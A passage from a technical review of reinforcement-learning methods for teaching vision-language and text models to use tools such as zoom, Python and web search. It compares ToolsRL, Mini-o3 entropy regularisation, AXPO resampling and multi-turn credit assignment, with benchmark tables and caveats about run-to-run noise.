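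The first stage rewards only correct tool use and correct formatting. A typical task lists the objects mentioned in a question and asks the model to zoom in on each one and report which zoom found it. The trainer knows where the objects are and scores a crop by

$$\text{ModF1}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+0.1\,FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of target pixels inside the crop, $FP$ the number of other pixels inside it and $FN$ the number of target pixels it misses. If a crop of 1,000 pixels contains the whole of a 100-pixel target, it scores 0.69. The ordinary F1 score, which gives $FP$ full weight, would be 0.18. A generous crop therefore still earns most of the reward, as it should, because the model can still see the object. For rotated pages, the model earns the reward by turning the image upright, and for drawing tasks the reward rises as the mark gets closer to the right place.

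The second stage rewards only correct answers and correct formatting. The model still made about three to five tool calls per question, compared with about one for a model that had trained on answers from the start. By the second stage, a lack of skill with the tools no longer limited how much the model used them.

The gains were largest on tasks that most needed the tools. On rotated and flipped documents, ToolsRL scored 77.3, compared with 62.6 for training on answers alone. On Visual Probe, it scored 46.5 against 41.9, but on a test of ordinary tables it did slightly worse. ToolsRL trained for 200 extra steps, but they can't fully explain the gains, because two-stage versions with only half of the tool reward scored 60.3 and 65.4 on the documents. Using both kinds of reward at once scored 58.1.

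Easy examples could also undermine the first stage. When Dong and colleagues included pages that were already upright, the model often named the original image as the correct one, regardless of what its tools had produced. Removing those pages raised the document score from 67.1 to 79.4.

### Choosing questions that need the tool

The training questions are the other cause of the trap. In *Reinforcing VLMs to Use Tools for Detailed Visual Reasoning Under Resource Constraints*, Kumar, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Groundlight, a computer vision company, used different questions. They took them from TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and used GRPO to teach Qwen2.5-VL-3B to zoom without a cold start.

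Many questions in the full set didn't need the zoom. Kumar and colleagues then tried training on only the questions where the untrained model scored zero. The model learned to zoom even without a reward for tool use, which supports the idea that easy questions are part of the reason it learns to avoid the tool. But it generalised poorly, scoring 71.7% on V\*, below the untrained model's 74.4%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that too few of its answers earned any reward for correctness.

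The best mix contained every question on which the untrained model averaged below 0.5 out of 1, so it favoured difficult questions but included some the model could sometimes answer. The model trained on this mix scored 80.1% on V\*.

Kumar and colleagues also made the tool easier to use, so the mix doesn't account for all of the improvement. Their model only had to name a point, and the tool returned a fixed-size crop around it. An earlier version that required a full rectangle brought no improvement. They also kept a small reward of up to 0.1 for calls that ran successfully.

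### What each remedy costs

| | Pixel Reasoner | ToolsRL | Groundlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 7,500 example rollouts, written with GPT-4o | About 23,000 questions with known correct tool use | A test of the untrained model on every candidate question |
| Model size | 7 billion parameters | 7 billion | 3 billion |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 hours | 200 steps on tools, 200 on answers | 800 steps with small batches |
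| Hardware | 8 or 32 A800 GPUs (the paper gives both) | 32 H200 GPUs | 4 A100 GPUs |

The curiosity bonus takes almost no computation to calculate, but the tool calls it encourages add computation. Helm and Gurevych's training run with the bonus took 34.5 hours, 40% longer than training the same model without tools.

Groundlight's approach used by far the fewest resources, but its model's scores fell on other benchmarks, by 5.9 points on TextVQA, the source of its training questions, and by 5.7 points on HR-Bench 8K. Kumar and colleagues attribute the HR-Bench drop to training on small images.

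ToolsRL doesn't need example rollouts, but the trainer must know what correct tool use looks like. That is easy for a rotated page, where undoing the rotation is always right, but much harder for a web search, where many queries could work. The curiosity bonus only requires counting calls, so it would be easy to apply to other tools, but the count includes calls whose results the model ignores.

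## Mini-o3 on spatial questions: tool use vanishes while accuracy rises

Unlike Pixel Reasoner, which avoided a zoom tool it used badly, Mini-o3 was already good at zooming when its tool use collapsed. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 6,000 example rollouts with repeated zooms, then trained it with GRPO to find small targets in large, crowded pictures. The finished model can zoom dozens of times before it answers. It scored 48.0% on their hardest test questions, compared with 23.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

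Kim and colleagues trained this model further on 1,200 spatial questions, such as which of two objects is higher up or which one a person is facing. They tested it on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs, and averaged over eight answers per question. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 59.2%, while the rate of zoom-tool use in training fell from about 20% to about 2% by step 80. The written reasoning grew at first and then levelled off at around 130 tokens.

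Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on SAT, a set of 6,000 spatial questions. The tool-use rate started at about 40% and again fell almost to zero, so the small size of the earlier training set wasn't the cause.

### What the controls rule out

Length weighting can't explain this collapse, because Kim and colleagues used DAPO's loss, which weights all tokens equally.

Another possible cause is that rollouts with many zooms run out of turns. Lai and colleagues allowed six turns and 32,000 tokens in training, and at first more than 20% of rollouts exceeded one of these limits. Plain GRPO gives such a rollout a reward of 0, even if the model was about to find the answer, which teaches it to answer early. Their remedy, over-turn masking, replaces the advantage with

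$$A_i'=M_iA_i$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if rollout $i$ finished within both limits and 0 if it didn't. On the hardest questions, masking raised accuracy from 32.2% to 44.4%, and correct rollouts averaged 5.5 turns across the test set instead of 3.0. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) still uses the technique as a baseline.

Kim and colleagues adopted masking too, so the model wasn't penalised directly for running out of turns, though a small indirect effect may remain. If two of eight rollouts run out of turns, three answer correctly and three answer incorrectly, Lai and colleagues' formula still counts the two unfinished rollouts as zeros in the group mean. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, which sum to +1.55 across the six finished rollouts. This slightly favours direct answers if they nearly always finish. Kim and colleagues describe leaving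 unfinished rollouts out of the advantage calculation, which would make the total zero, but they also say they use the same technique as Mini-o3.

The simplest remaining explanation is that rollouts with a zoom were right less often. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra steps of making and reading a crop put zooming at a disadvantage, but concede that they haven't established a cause. They don't report separate success rates for rollouts with and without a zoom, which the share equation needs. Spillover from other questions is also possible. Random drift is less likely, because zooming fell on both datasets. Training also had no KL penalty to slow the fall.

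### Paying the model to zoom

Kim and colleagues next tried a tool bonus from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, who had used it to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom without a cold start. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+R_{\text{format}}+\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}}>0]\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is for a correct answer, $R_{\text{format}}$ for a well-formed response and $R_{\text{tool}}$ for zooming at least once. The model gets the tool bonus only if its answer is correct.

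If a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is $\lambda$, training favours zooming whenever

$$(1+\lambda)\,s_T>s_D$$

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* sets the tool bonus to 1 in its version of DeepEyes. With this bonus, zooming earns more reward on average even if it succeeds only slightly more than half as often as answering directly. In groups where every answer is correct, even a small tool bonus has a large effect, just as a small brevity bonus does.

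With the bonus, Mini-o3's tool-use rate rose to 100% and its reasoning got shorter, but its accuracy reached only 59.9%, 0.7 points higher than without the bonus.

Pixel Reasoner's curiosity bonus pushed the tool-use rate to nearly 100% within 20 steps and also brought little improvement. That bonus is zero once 30% of a question's rollouts use the tool, and Kim and colleagues say they kept the original settings. Something else must have raised the rate further, but they don't explain what.

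### Encouraging variety instead

The best run rewarded the model for being less predictable. Entropy regularisation adds the average entropy of the model's token choices, $\bar H$, to the training objective:

$$J_{\text{ent}}=J+\lambda_t\bar H,\qquad \lambda_t=0.03\,\max(0.9-H_t,\,0)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the current batch. When $H_t$ falls to 0.5, $\lambda_t$ is 0.012, and when $H_t$ is above 0.9, the extra term disappears. Kim and colleagues first tried a fixed weight. Small weights had no effect, and large ones could make the model mix languages or repeat itself endlessly.

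| Run | Accuracy on 3DSRBench | Tool-use rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 59.2% | 20% to 2% |
| Tool bonus | 59.9% | 20% to 100% |
| Entropy regularisation | 62.9% | 20% to 3% |
| Zoom banned | 58.1% | 0% throughout |
| Zoom banned, entropy regularisation | 57.8% | 0% throughout |

With the entropy term, the model still stopped using the zoom tool, but its accuracy was 3.7 points higher than with a reward for correct answers alone. Using the term for only the first 60 steps gave 62.5% accuracy, so most of the benefit came early.

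Kim and colleagues measured how varied the zooms were by sampling 50 rollouts for each training question from the models at step 40. They calculated the overlap between pairs of crops as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The average overlap was 0.554 for the model trained only for correct answers, 0.557 with the tool bonus and 0.494 with entropy regularisation. The tool bonus had roughly tripled the number of crops per question, but the crops were no more varied. In one example, both a stroller and a doorway mattered to the question, but the model trained only for correct answers mostly cropped a man's upper body. The entropy-regularised model also cropped the stroller.

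The wording of the reasoning before a zoom also became more repetitive in the runs with and without the tool bonus, and stayed more varied with entropy regularisation. The entropy-regularised model's crops were about as relevant as the others', judging by how well they matched the question's nouns. However, the entropy term is meant to increase variety, so these measurements mainly confirm that it did. They don't prove that more varied crops caused the higher accuracy.

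The gain carried over slightly to CV-Bench-3D, a test of depth perception, but only with entropy regularisation, which raised Mini-o3's score from 77.6% before the spatial training to 78.8%. The score fell to 76.7% after training for correct answers alone and to 74.5% with the tool bonus. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no zoom training, scored 82.9%.

Kim and colleagues also ran a check on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, using a different system with tools for reading text, detecting objects and outlining regions. Tool use again fell with the plain reward and with entropy regularisation, and rose to nearly 100% with a tool bonus. Accuracy was 46.34% with the plain reward, 47.23% with the bonus and 48.78% with entropy regularisation, which would correspond to 209, 213 and 220 correct answers on a test set of 451 questions. The fall in tool use is decent evidence that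 the collapse isn't peculiar to zooming, but accuracy differences of four to eleven questions are weak evidence about which method is best.

### Does early zooming leave a lasting benefit?

Kim and colleagues see the zoom as scaffolding because they think early zooms expose the model to useful evidence, and the model keeps what it learns after it stops zooming. Their first argument is that the model trained with the zoom available scored 59.2%, compared with 58.1% for the one that could never zoom.

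A gap of 1.1 points is too small to carry this claim. Kim and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, but other GRPO experiments give a rough idea of the noise:

- In *WinDOM* (2026), three runs of a vision-language model that locates items on computer screens differed by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the test.
- In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three GRPO runs scored 7.6%, 8.4% and 8.7% on AIME problems, a range of 1.1 points.
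- In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the standard deviation across three GRPO runs was about 0.45 points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

If Kim and colleagues' runs also had a standard deviation of 0.45, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 1.1 points about one time in twelve. A score on a single benchmark may well vary more between runs than an average over six benchmarks.

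Having many test questions doesn't remove this problem. Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026) caution in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* that significance tests on their own single runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compare particular checkpoints, not the range of results that different seeds would produce.

The marking also adds some uncertainty. A language model matched each response to one of the answer options. People checked 128 responses per run and disagreed with its choice on 2.3% of them for the plain reward, 5.5% for entropy regularisation and 6.3% for the tool bonus. Kim and colleagues report no such check for the runs without a zoom. They also report plain average accuracy, which counts lucky guesses as correct. According to *3DSRBench* (2024), every question has two or four options, and the benchmark's own scoring pairs images with opposite answers to limit guessing.

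The second comparison is much stronger. With entropy regularisation, the model scored 62.9% when it could zoom and 57.8% when it couldn't. Seed noise of the size above can't plausibly explain that 5.1-point gap. If the zoom rate at test time was close to the 3% seen in training, the few remaining zooms can't explain it either, because they would add only about three points even if every one corrected a wrong answer.

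So access to the zoom during training probably helped in this setup. Whether the model learned anything lasting from the crops is less clear. The ban also stopped a model with a strong zooming habit from writing the marker that opens a zoom, which could have disrupted its answers. The run with early entropy regularisation can't rule this out, because it changed when the model received the entropy term, not when it could zoom. A better test would allow zooming for the first 40 steps, then remove it, and compare that model with one that never zoomed, using several seeds for each.

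### Better zooming or better eyesight

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test. They trained two models with GRPO on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, and rewarded only correct answers. At regular intervals, they tested each model with the zoom on and off. The table gives average accuracy on six visual search benchmarks, in per cent.

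| Model | Zoom off, before | Zoom off, after | Zoom on, before | Zoom on, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4 | 63.4 | 41.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 69.3 | 61.2 | 74.2 |

Both models became much better at answering without the zoom. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no earlier training with this tool, and zooming at first lowered its accuracy by about six points but later raised it by two. Qwen3-VL-8B could already use the zoom, and its gain from zooming shrank from about eight points to five.

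To measure the tool's share of the change, let $f_{\text{off}}(t)$ be the change in accuracy with the zoom off since the start of training, and $\Delta(t)$ the change in the difference between zoom-on and zoom-off accuracy. The tool's share is

$$S_{\text{tool}}=\frac{\int|\Delta(t)|\,dt}{\int|f_{\text{off}}(t)|\,dt+\int|\Delta(t)|\,dt}$$

The measure came to 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (95% interval 0.20 to 0.41) and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL-8B (0.10 to 0.31). Because it ignores direction, the measure is positive for Qwen3-VL-8B although the tool was becoming less useful relative to answering without it.

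The models mostly learned to avoid being misled by their zooms. Before training, when Qwen2.5-VL-7B zoomed on a question it could answer without zooming, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time. After training, this fell to 4.4%. On questions it couldn't answer without zooming, zooming led to a correct answer 9.7% of the time before training and 13.2% afterwards. The questions it still couldn't answer without zooming after training were harder, so this comparison somewhat understates the progress. On the questions the model had failed at the start, its zooms became substantially more successful. A bonus of 0.1 for correct answers with a zoom made Qwen2.5-VL-7B zoom more, which increased both the number of answers that zooming corrected and the number it made wrong.

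Ma and colleagues then trained both models without the zoom. If early zooming leaves a lasting benefit, these models should do worse than those trained with the zoom when neither can use it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.4% after training without the zoom and 63.6% after training with it; Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67.8% and 68.1%, respectively. (These final scores differ slightly from those in the table.) Across checkpoints during training, the two versions of each model were nearly two points apart on average, which is another reason not to read much into Kim and colleagues' 1.1 points.

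This result is evidence against the idea that training with a zoom tool generally provides scaffolding. It doesn't contradict the 5.1-point gap, because Ma and colleagues used no entropy term and trained mostly on visual search.

*Tool-to-Self* (2026) gives the idea some support. Training with tools was faster than training the same model without them, and it peaked at a score of 0.76, compared with 0.72. But its score then declined while the other run kept improving. At the peak, the tool-trained model could solve without tools about 19% of the relevant questions that the other model failed, and this share later fell to 14%. The measure leaves out questions that only the model trained without tools solved. Two runs that differed only in their seed would also disagree on some questions, so part of the 19% may be noise.

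### When dropping the zoom does harm

Losing the zoom tool should be harmless on questions where the model can already see the relevant details in the full image. *Tool-to-Self* distinguishes these questions from ones that depend on details lost when the model encodes the image.

Most 3DSRBench questions probably belong to the first kind. The photographs come from the COCO collection and are typically about 640 by 480 pixels, or 0.3 million pixels. Lai and colleagues let Mini-o3 take in up to 2 million pixels per image, so a crop would enlarge the details without adding any. An 8K picture, by contrast, has about 33 million pixels, and the model would receive a version shrunk to about a sixteenth of that. A crop from the original would then add details missing from the shrunken version.

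In Zheng and colleagues' run without a tool bonus, Qwen2.5-VL-7B soon stopped zooming. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Text reasoning only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |
| Zoom available, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Bonus for any zoom | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Bonus for a zoom with a correct answer | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |

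On V\*, the model that stopped zooming was only 2.7 points behind the one with the conditional bonus. On the 8K images, it was 17.2 points behind and scored lower than it had before training.

The 4K result is stranger because the model that stopped zooming scored 53.4%, while the one trained on text reasoning alone scored 75.4%, slightly more than the best zooming model. The lack of zooming therefore can't explain the low score. A tool that the model no longer uses may still lower its accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that, before training, describing the zoom in the prompt but blocking its use lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and with only one run reported, the 4K score might also be due to chance.

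Average accuracy can also rise while the model fails questions on which it should have zoomed. Ma and colleagues looked at 370 cases in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed a question without the zoom, both before and after training, and still failed when it could zoom. In 271 of them, it hadn't tried to zoom. They examined 100 of the 271 and judged that the model should have used the zoom in 82 of them. In the other 99 cases the model did zoom, but it chose the wrong region in 52.

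Losing tool use didn't hurt Mini-o3 on the spatial questions, where its accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues don't report how the retrained model does on visual search, so it may also have stopped zooming in on the large, crowded pictures that Lai and colleagues built it to handle.

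## Qwen3-VL-Thinking: tool calls that stay rare and often fail together

Training can teach tool use badly without making it disappear. Kang and colleagues, from the chip maker NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, trained Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model that reasons at length before it answers. Under GRPO, with Python, web search and zoom available, its tool-use rate was about 27% at the first step and stayed between 20% and 35% for the rest of training. (A direct answer here is again a rollout with no tool call.)

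The paper attributes this to a "Thinking-Acting Gap." The model has had a lot of training in reasoning, and when one line of reasoning fails, it can try another. It has had much less training in tool calls, where a few tokens trigger a response it can't predict or control.

The starting rate probably comes from the cold start. A 32-billion-parameter version of the same model generated the 64,274 example rollouts, and about a quarter of them contained a tool call. For reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues removed problems that the cold-started model solved in all four attempts or that the larger model failed in all four. They then added 22,000 hard questions.

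### A steady rate, with one exception

On their project page, *Agent eXplorative Policy Optimization*, Kang and colleagues call the problem "Tool Collapse" and say that tool use shrinks under GRPO, but their training measurements show a flat rate. The table gives the tool-use rate, in per cent, on nine test benchmarks. These rates are higher than in training, probably because six of the benchmarks involve fine details in large images or facts from the web.

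| Model size | Untrained | GRPO only | Cold start only | Cold start, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 89.5 | 96.6 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| 4 billion | 64.9 | 37.5 | 72.0 | 64.6 |
| 8 billion | 77.0 | 65.6 | 69.0 | 69.0 |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, tool use fell during the cold start, and GRPO then left it unchanged.

The 4-billion-parameter model came closest to a collapse when trained without a cold start, and the effect on accuracy depended on the task. On MathVision's mathematics problems, tool use fell from 25.7% to 2.3% while accuracy rose from 48.0% to 52.5%. On MMSearch, which asks about recent events, tool use fell from 95.7% to 63.0% and accuracy from 37.8% to 23.8%. Reasoning alone is often enough to solve a mathematics problem but can't supply news the model has never seen.

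### Calls that fail together

Kang and colleagues also split each group of eight rollouts into those that used a tool and those that didn't. On about 40% of the questions where the model tried a tool, every tool-using rollout was wrong. For direct answers, the figure was about 25%.

Suppose two of the eight rollouts use a tool and both are wrong, while three of the six direct answers are right. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, so training makes both tool calls less likely. If the direct answers are all wrong too, every advantage is zero. The model doesn't get an example of a successful call in either case.

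A group usually contains fewer rollouts that use tools than rollouts that don't, and a smaller set is more likely to fail together, so the 40% and 25% figures don't prove that tool-using rollouts are less accurate. If every rollout had an independent 50% chance of being right, two would both fail 25% of the time, but six would all fail less than 2% of the time. By the share equation, a large average disadvantage for tool use should also have lowered the tool-use rate. Since the rate stayed flat, rollouts with and without tools probably did about equally well overall, or the effects of different questions cancelled out.

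### Sampling the call again

The remedy, Agent Explorative Policy Optimization (AXPO), is based on the idea that the reasoning before a failed tool call may be sound. For example, a model might rightly decide to zoom in on a sign but crop the wrong part of the image. It then only needs to try the call again.

This only helps if the same reasoning can lead to different calls. To check, Kang and colleagues kept the reasoning from failed rollouts fixed, sampled 16 new calls from each, and had a language model sort the calls by meaning. The 16 calls fell into about three kinds on average, but in roughly 30% of cases all 16 were the same kind.

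AXPO adds the following steps to ordinary GRPO:

1. The trainer looks for groups in which at least one rollout used a tool and every tool-using rollout was wrong. The direct answers may be right or wrong.
2. It ranks the failed rollouts by the average probability the model gave to the tokens of the call, and picks the least confident first. Each eligible question gets one pick before any gets a second.
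3. It keeps the text up to and including the marker that opens the first tool call. From there, the model writes four new continuations, each with its own call and final answer.
4. The four continuations form a separate group, and their advantages apply only to the new text.
5. The kept text, or prefix, earns 1 if any of the four continuations is right and 0 otherwise. This replaces the failed rollout's reward in the original group. The update leaves out the rest of the failed rollout.

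AXPO limits the extra continuations to 25% of the number of ordinary rollouts. With eight rollouts per question and four continuations per prefix, that allows one prefix for every two questions in the batch. AXPO uses the model's confidence instead of entropy because the sampling software already provides confidence, while computing entropy would take extra work. The two measures had a correlation of 0.84 on failed calls.

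If $r_1,\dots,r_4$ are the rewards of the continuations and $R$ is the reward of the prefix, the two advantages are

$$A_k^{\text{new}}=\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)},\qquad A^{\text{prefix}}=\frac{R-\operatorname{mean}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_8)}{\operatorname{std}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_8)}$$

where $\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_8$ are the original group's rewards with $R$ in place of the failed rollout's 0.

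Suppose the trainer resamples one of the two failed calls in the group above, and one of the four continuations is right. That continuation gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58, which trains the model to favor that version of the call. The prefix now counts as a success, so the group has four successes out of eight and the prefix's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1.00. If all four continuations fail, their advantages are zero and the prefix's advantage stays at −0.77.

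Separate advantages keep the shared reasoning from being both penalised for the failed rollout and rewarded for the successful continuation. Credit assignment within a continuation is still as coarse as in plain GRPO.

### A hidden bonus for calling

The marker that opens the tool call is part of the prefix, so the prefix reward also trains the decision to use a tool. That reward is generous because AXPO treats the prefix as a full success, even though in the example it led to a right answer in only one of five attempts, counting the original, while half of the direct answers were right.

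*Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also resamples from a fixed prefix, but it gives the prefix the average advantage of all its continuations. In the example, averaging the five outcomes would give the prefix a reward of 0.2. The group's mean would then be 0.4, so the prefix would still be below average and training would still discourage the call.

AXPO therefore contains something like a tool bonus, although Kang and colleagues say it leaves the reward unchanged. If each continuation has a 20% chance of being right, at least one of the four is right 59% of the time. Crediting the call for a single success makes sense if the model will soon learn to make the call well, since the update also trains it on the successful version. If the tool isn't useful for the question, the model only learns to call it more often.

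### Why not sample more full rollouts?

A simpler way to find a successful call would be to sample more full rollouts. Kang and colleagues prove a proposition that compares the two methods. Let $q$ be the tool-use rate on a question, $s_T$ the success rate of its tool-using rollouts, and $s_{\text{prefix}}$ the success rate of continuations from the chosen prefix. A full rollout both uses a tool and is right with probability $q s_T$. If $s_{\text{prefix}}\ge q s_T$, then for any number of samples $N$,

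$$1-(1-s_{\text{prefix}})^N\ \ge\ 1-(1-q s_T)^N$$

Each side of the inequality is the probability of getting at least one correct tool-using rollout. The inequality holds because raising the chance of success on each try can't lower the chance of succeeding at least once. Resampling has the advantage that every continuation uses a tool, while most full rollouts don't.

For example, suppose 27% of rollouts use a tool and 40% of those are right. Four full rollouts then have a 37% chance of including a correct one that uses a tool. Four continuations from an average tool-using prefix, which leads to a right answer 40% of the time, have an 87% chance. That chance falls to 59% if the prefix leads to a right answer 20% of the time, and to 34%, slightly worse than with full rollouts, if it does so 10% of the time.

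The condition on the prefix may not hold, because AXPO chooses prefixes only from failed rollouts, and these prefixes are probably worse than average. Resampling found a correct call for about 12% of the failed sets of tool-using rollouts at each step (about 15% according to an appendix), so most sets still gave the model no successful call to learn from.

The experiments are more informative than the proposition. Kang and colleagues compared several methods on the 8-billion-parameter model, all after the same cold start. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on four of the nine benchmarks.

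| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.9 |
| GRPO with 100% more rollouts | 52.4 |
| GRPO with a tool bonus | 50.8 |
| AXPO, but resampling full rollouts | 52.1 |
| AXPO | 53.9 |

AXPO with 25% extra sampling beat training with twice as many ordinary rollouts by 1.5 percentage points, though the paper's introduction gives the margin as 1.1. The gain probably doesn't come just from encouraging tool calls, because the run with an explicit bonus for tool calls did worse than plain GRPO.

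It is less clear which parts of AXPO matter. Accuracy was 51.4% without the prefix reward, 51.2% with the continuations in the original group, and 51.0% with prefixes chosen at random. All three are below plain GRPO, which does no resampling. Either the parts only work in combination or scores vary by about a point between training runs. Kang and colleagues repeated the tests but don't report repeating the training.

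Where to resample may also matter. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong et al., 2026) keeps the call and its result, then samples new continuations if the model seems uncertain. This can correct a misread search result but can't repair a bad query. The method scored 51.3% in Kang and colleagues' comparison. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) describes a related method for search agents, used when no rollout in a group earns the full reward. It keeps the best rollout up to the last search that found new evidence and resamples the rest, so it builds on successful calls, whereas AXPO replaces failed ones.

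### More calls, and somewhat better answers

AXPO was more accurate than GRPO at all three model sizes. The table gives average scores on all nine benchmarks, in per cent, with four attempts per question. "Any of four" is the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once.

| Model size | Measure | Cold start only | Then GRPO | Then AXPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Accuracy | 46.2 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
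| 2 billion | Any of four | 64.5 | 66.8 | 69.6 |
| 4 billion | Accuracy | 57.6 | 58.8 | 60.2 |
| 4 billion | Any of four | 71.7 | 71.7 | 74.1 |
| 8 billion | Accuracy | 58.5 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | Any of four | 72.2 | 74.0 | 75.8 |

The accuracy gains of 1.1 to 1.8 points are small, and any one of them could be partly luck, but luck is less likely to explain all three. The 8-billion-parameter model also beat the untrained 32-billion-parameter model on the second measure, 75.8% to 75.1%, but not on average accuracy.

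During training, the tool-use rate rose by 28 percentage points with AXPO but stayed near 30% with GRPO. On the test benchmarks, the smallest, middle and largest AXPO models used tools in 81.9%, 86.9% and 82.9% of rollouts, 11 to 22 points more than the GRPO models.

The share of questions on which every tool-using rollout failed was also about 17 points lower with AXPO. Part of the drop occurs because a set of failed calls no longer counts as failed once resampling finds a correct one. At a recovery rate of 12%, that would account for only about three points. Better calls could explain some of the rest, as could the higher tool-use rate, since all the tool-using rollouts on a question are less likely to fail when there are more of them.

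The largest accuracy gains did not come from using tools more often. The next table gives percentages for the 8-billion-parameter models after GRPO and after AXPO. The first three benchmarks test mathematics, the next four test perception of fine visual detail, and the last two test web search.

| Benchmark | Tool-use rate, GRPO | Tool-use rate, AXPO | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, AXPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
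| MathVision | 46.1 | 75.7 | 55.3 | 56.1 |
| DynaMath | 30.7 | 63.9 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Math-VR | 7.6 | 29.1 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| V\* | 92.1 | 99.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| Visual Probe | 99.1 | 100.0 | 40.1 | 45.8 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 73.0 | 90.0 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 78.0 | 92.0 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| HR-MMSearch | 97.0 | 98.4 | 24.4 | 25.9 |
| MMSearch | 97.7 | 98.3 | 44.0 | 45.0 |

Tool use rose most on the three mathematics benchmarks, where accuracy rose by less than a point. The biggest gain in accuracy was on Visual Probe, where the GRPO model already called a tool almost every time. In the 4-billion-parameter model, tool use on DynaMath rose from 27.7% to 96.2%, while accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.4%. These results support Kim and colleagues' view that frequent tool use shouldn't be the goal in itself.

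Better use of the tools probably explains some of the improvement. On questions where both 8-billion-parameter models called a tool, the AXPO model was more accurate with each of the three tools. One HR-MMSearch question shows a fashion show and asks when the mayor of the designer's home city was born. Both models searched for the designer's birthplace and found it was Dublin. The AXPO model then searched for Dublin's mayor and got the right answer, 1984. The GRPO model stopped after one search and guessed 1945, the designer's birth year.

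The AXPO model also benefited more from a tool it hadn't trained with. When Kang and colleagues gave both models an image search simulated with GPT-5.4, accuracy on MMSearch rose by 4.6 points for the AXPO model and 2.8 for the GRPO model.

Some of AXPO's gain could still come from better perception or reasoning, as most of the improvement did in Ma and colleagues' zoom experiments. Kang and colleagues report scores without tools only for the untrained models, so it is unclear how much of AXPO's advantage over GRPO depends on the tools.

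## Text agents whose tool calls are penalised for later mistakes

When a model makes a mistake after a tool call, GRPO penalises the call along with the mistake, even if the call returned exactly what the model needed. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies how this affects language models that run Python code while solving mathematics problems.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 500 steps with a multi-turn version of GRPO, rewarding only the final answer. (A turn is one stretch of model output that ends in a tool call or an answer.) Test accuracy rose to 39.0% by step 200, then fell to 26.6% by step 500. The reference model without tools scored 35%.

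| | Steps 1–200 | Steps 201–500 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use rate | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that ran successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct rollout | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per incorrect rollout | 1.13 | 2.03 |

The model called Python about as often as before, but more than half of the later calls failed.

### How the credit adds up

The multi-turn method computes the mean and standard deviation of the reward over turns, so a rollout with four turns counts four times. Suppose the correct rollouts in a group contain $M_+$ turns and $K_+$ tool tokens (tokens that form part of a call), and the incorrect ones contain $M_-$ and $K_-$. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages are

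$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{M_-}{M_+}},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{\frac{M_+}{M_-}}$$

Adding up the advantages of all the tool tokens gives

$$K_+A_++K_-A_-=\sqrt{M_+M_-}\left(\frac{K_+}{M_+}-\frac{K_-}{M_-}\right)$$

The total credit for tool tokens is therefore negative whenever incorrect rollouts contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones. (The update also divides by the number of tokens in the group, which doesn't change the sign.)

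For example, suppose three correct rollouts have two turns and 60 tool tokens each, and one incorrect rollout has four turns and 200 tool tokens. The advantages are +0.82 for the correct rollouts and −1.22 for the incorrect one. Summed over tool tokens, the correct rollouts contribute +147 and the incorrect one −245, for a total of −98, although three of the four rollouts succeeded. If the incorrect rollout had only 100 tool tokens, the total would be about +24. Ordinary GRPO, which counts each rollout once, would lower the original total to about −242.

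In the 3-billion-parameter model's run, incorrect rollouts averaged 24 more tool tokens per turn than correct ones during the first 200 steps and 122 more after that. The total credit was negative in 404 of the 500 batches.

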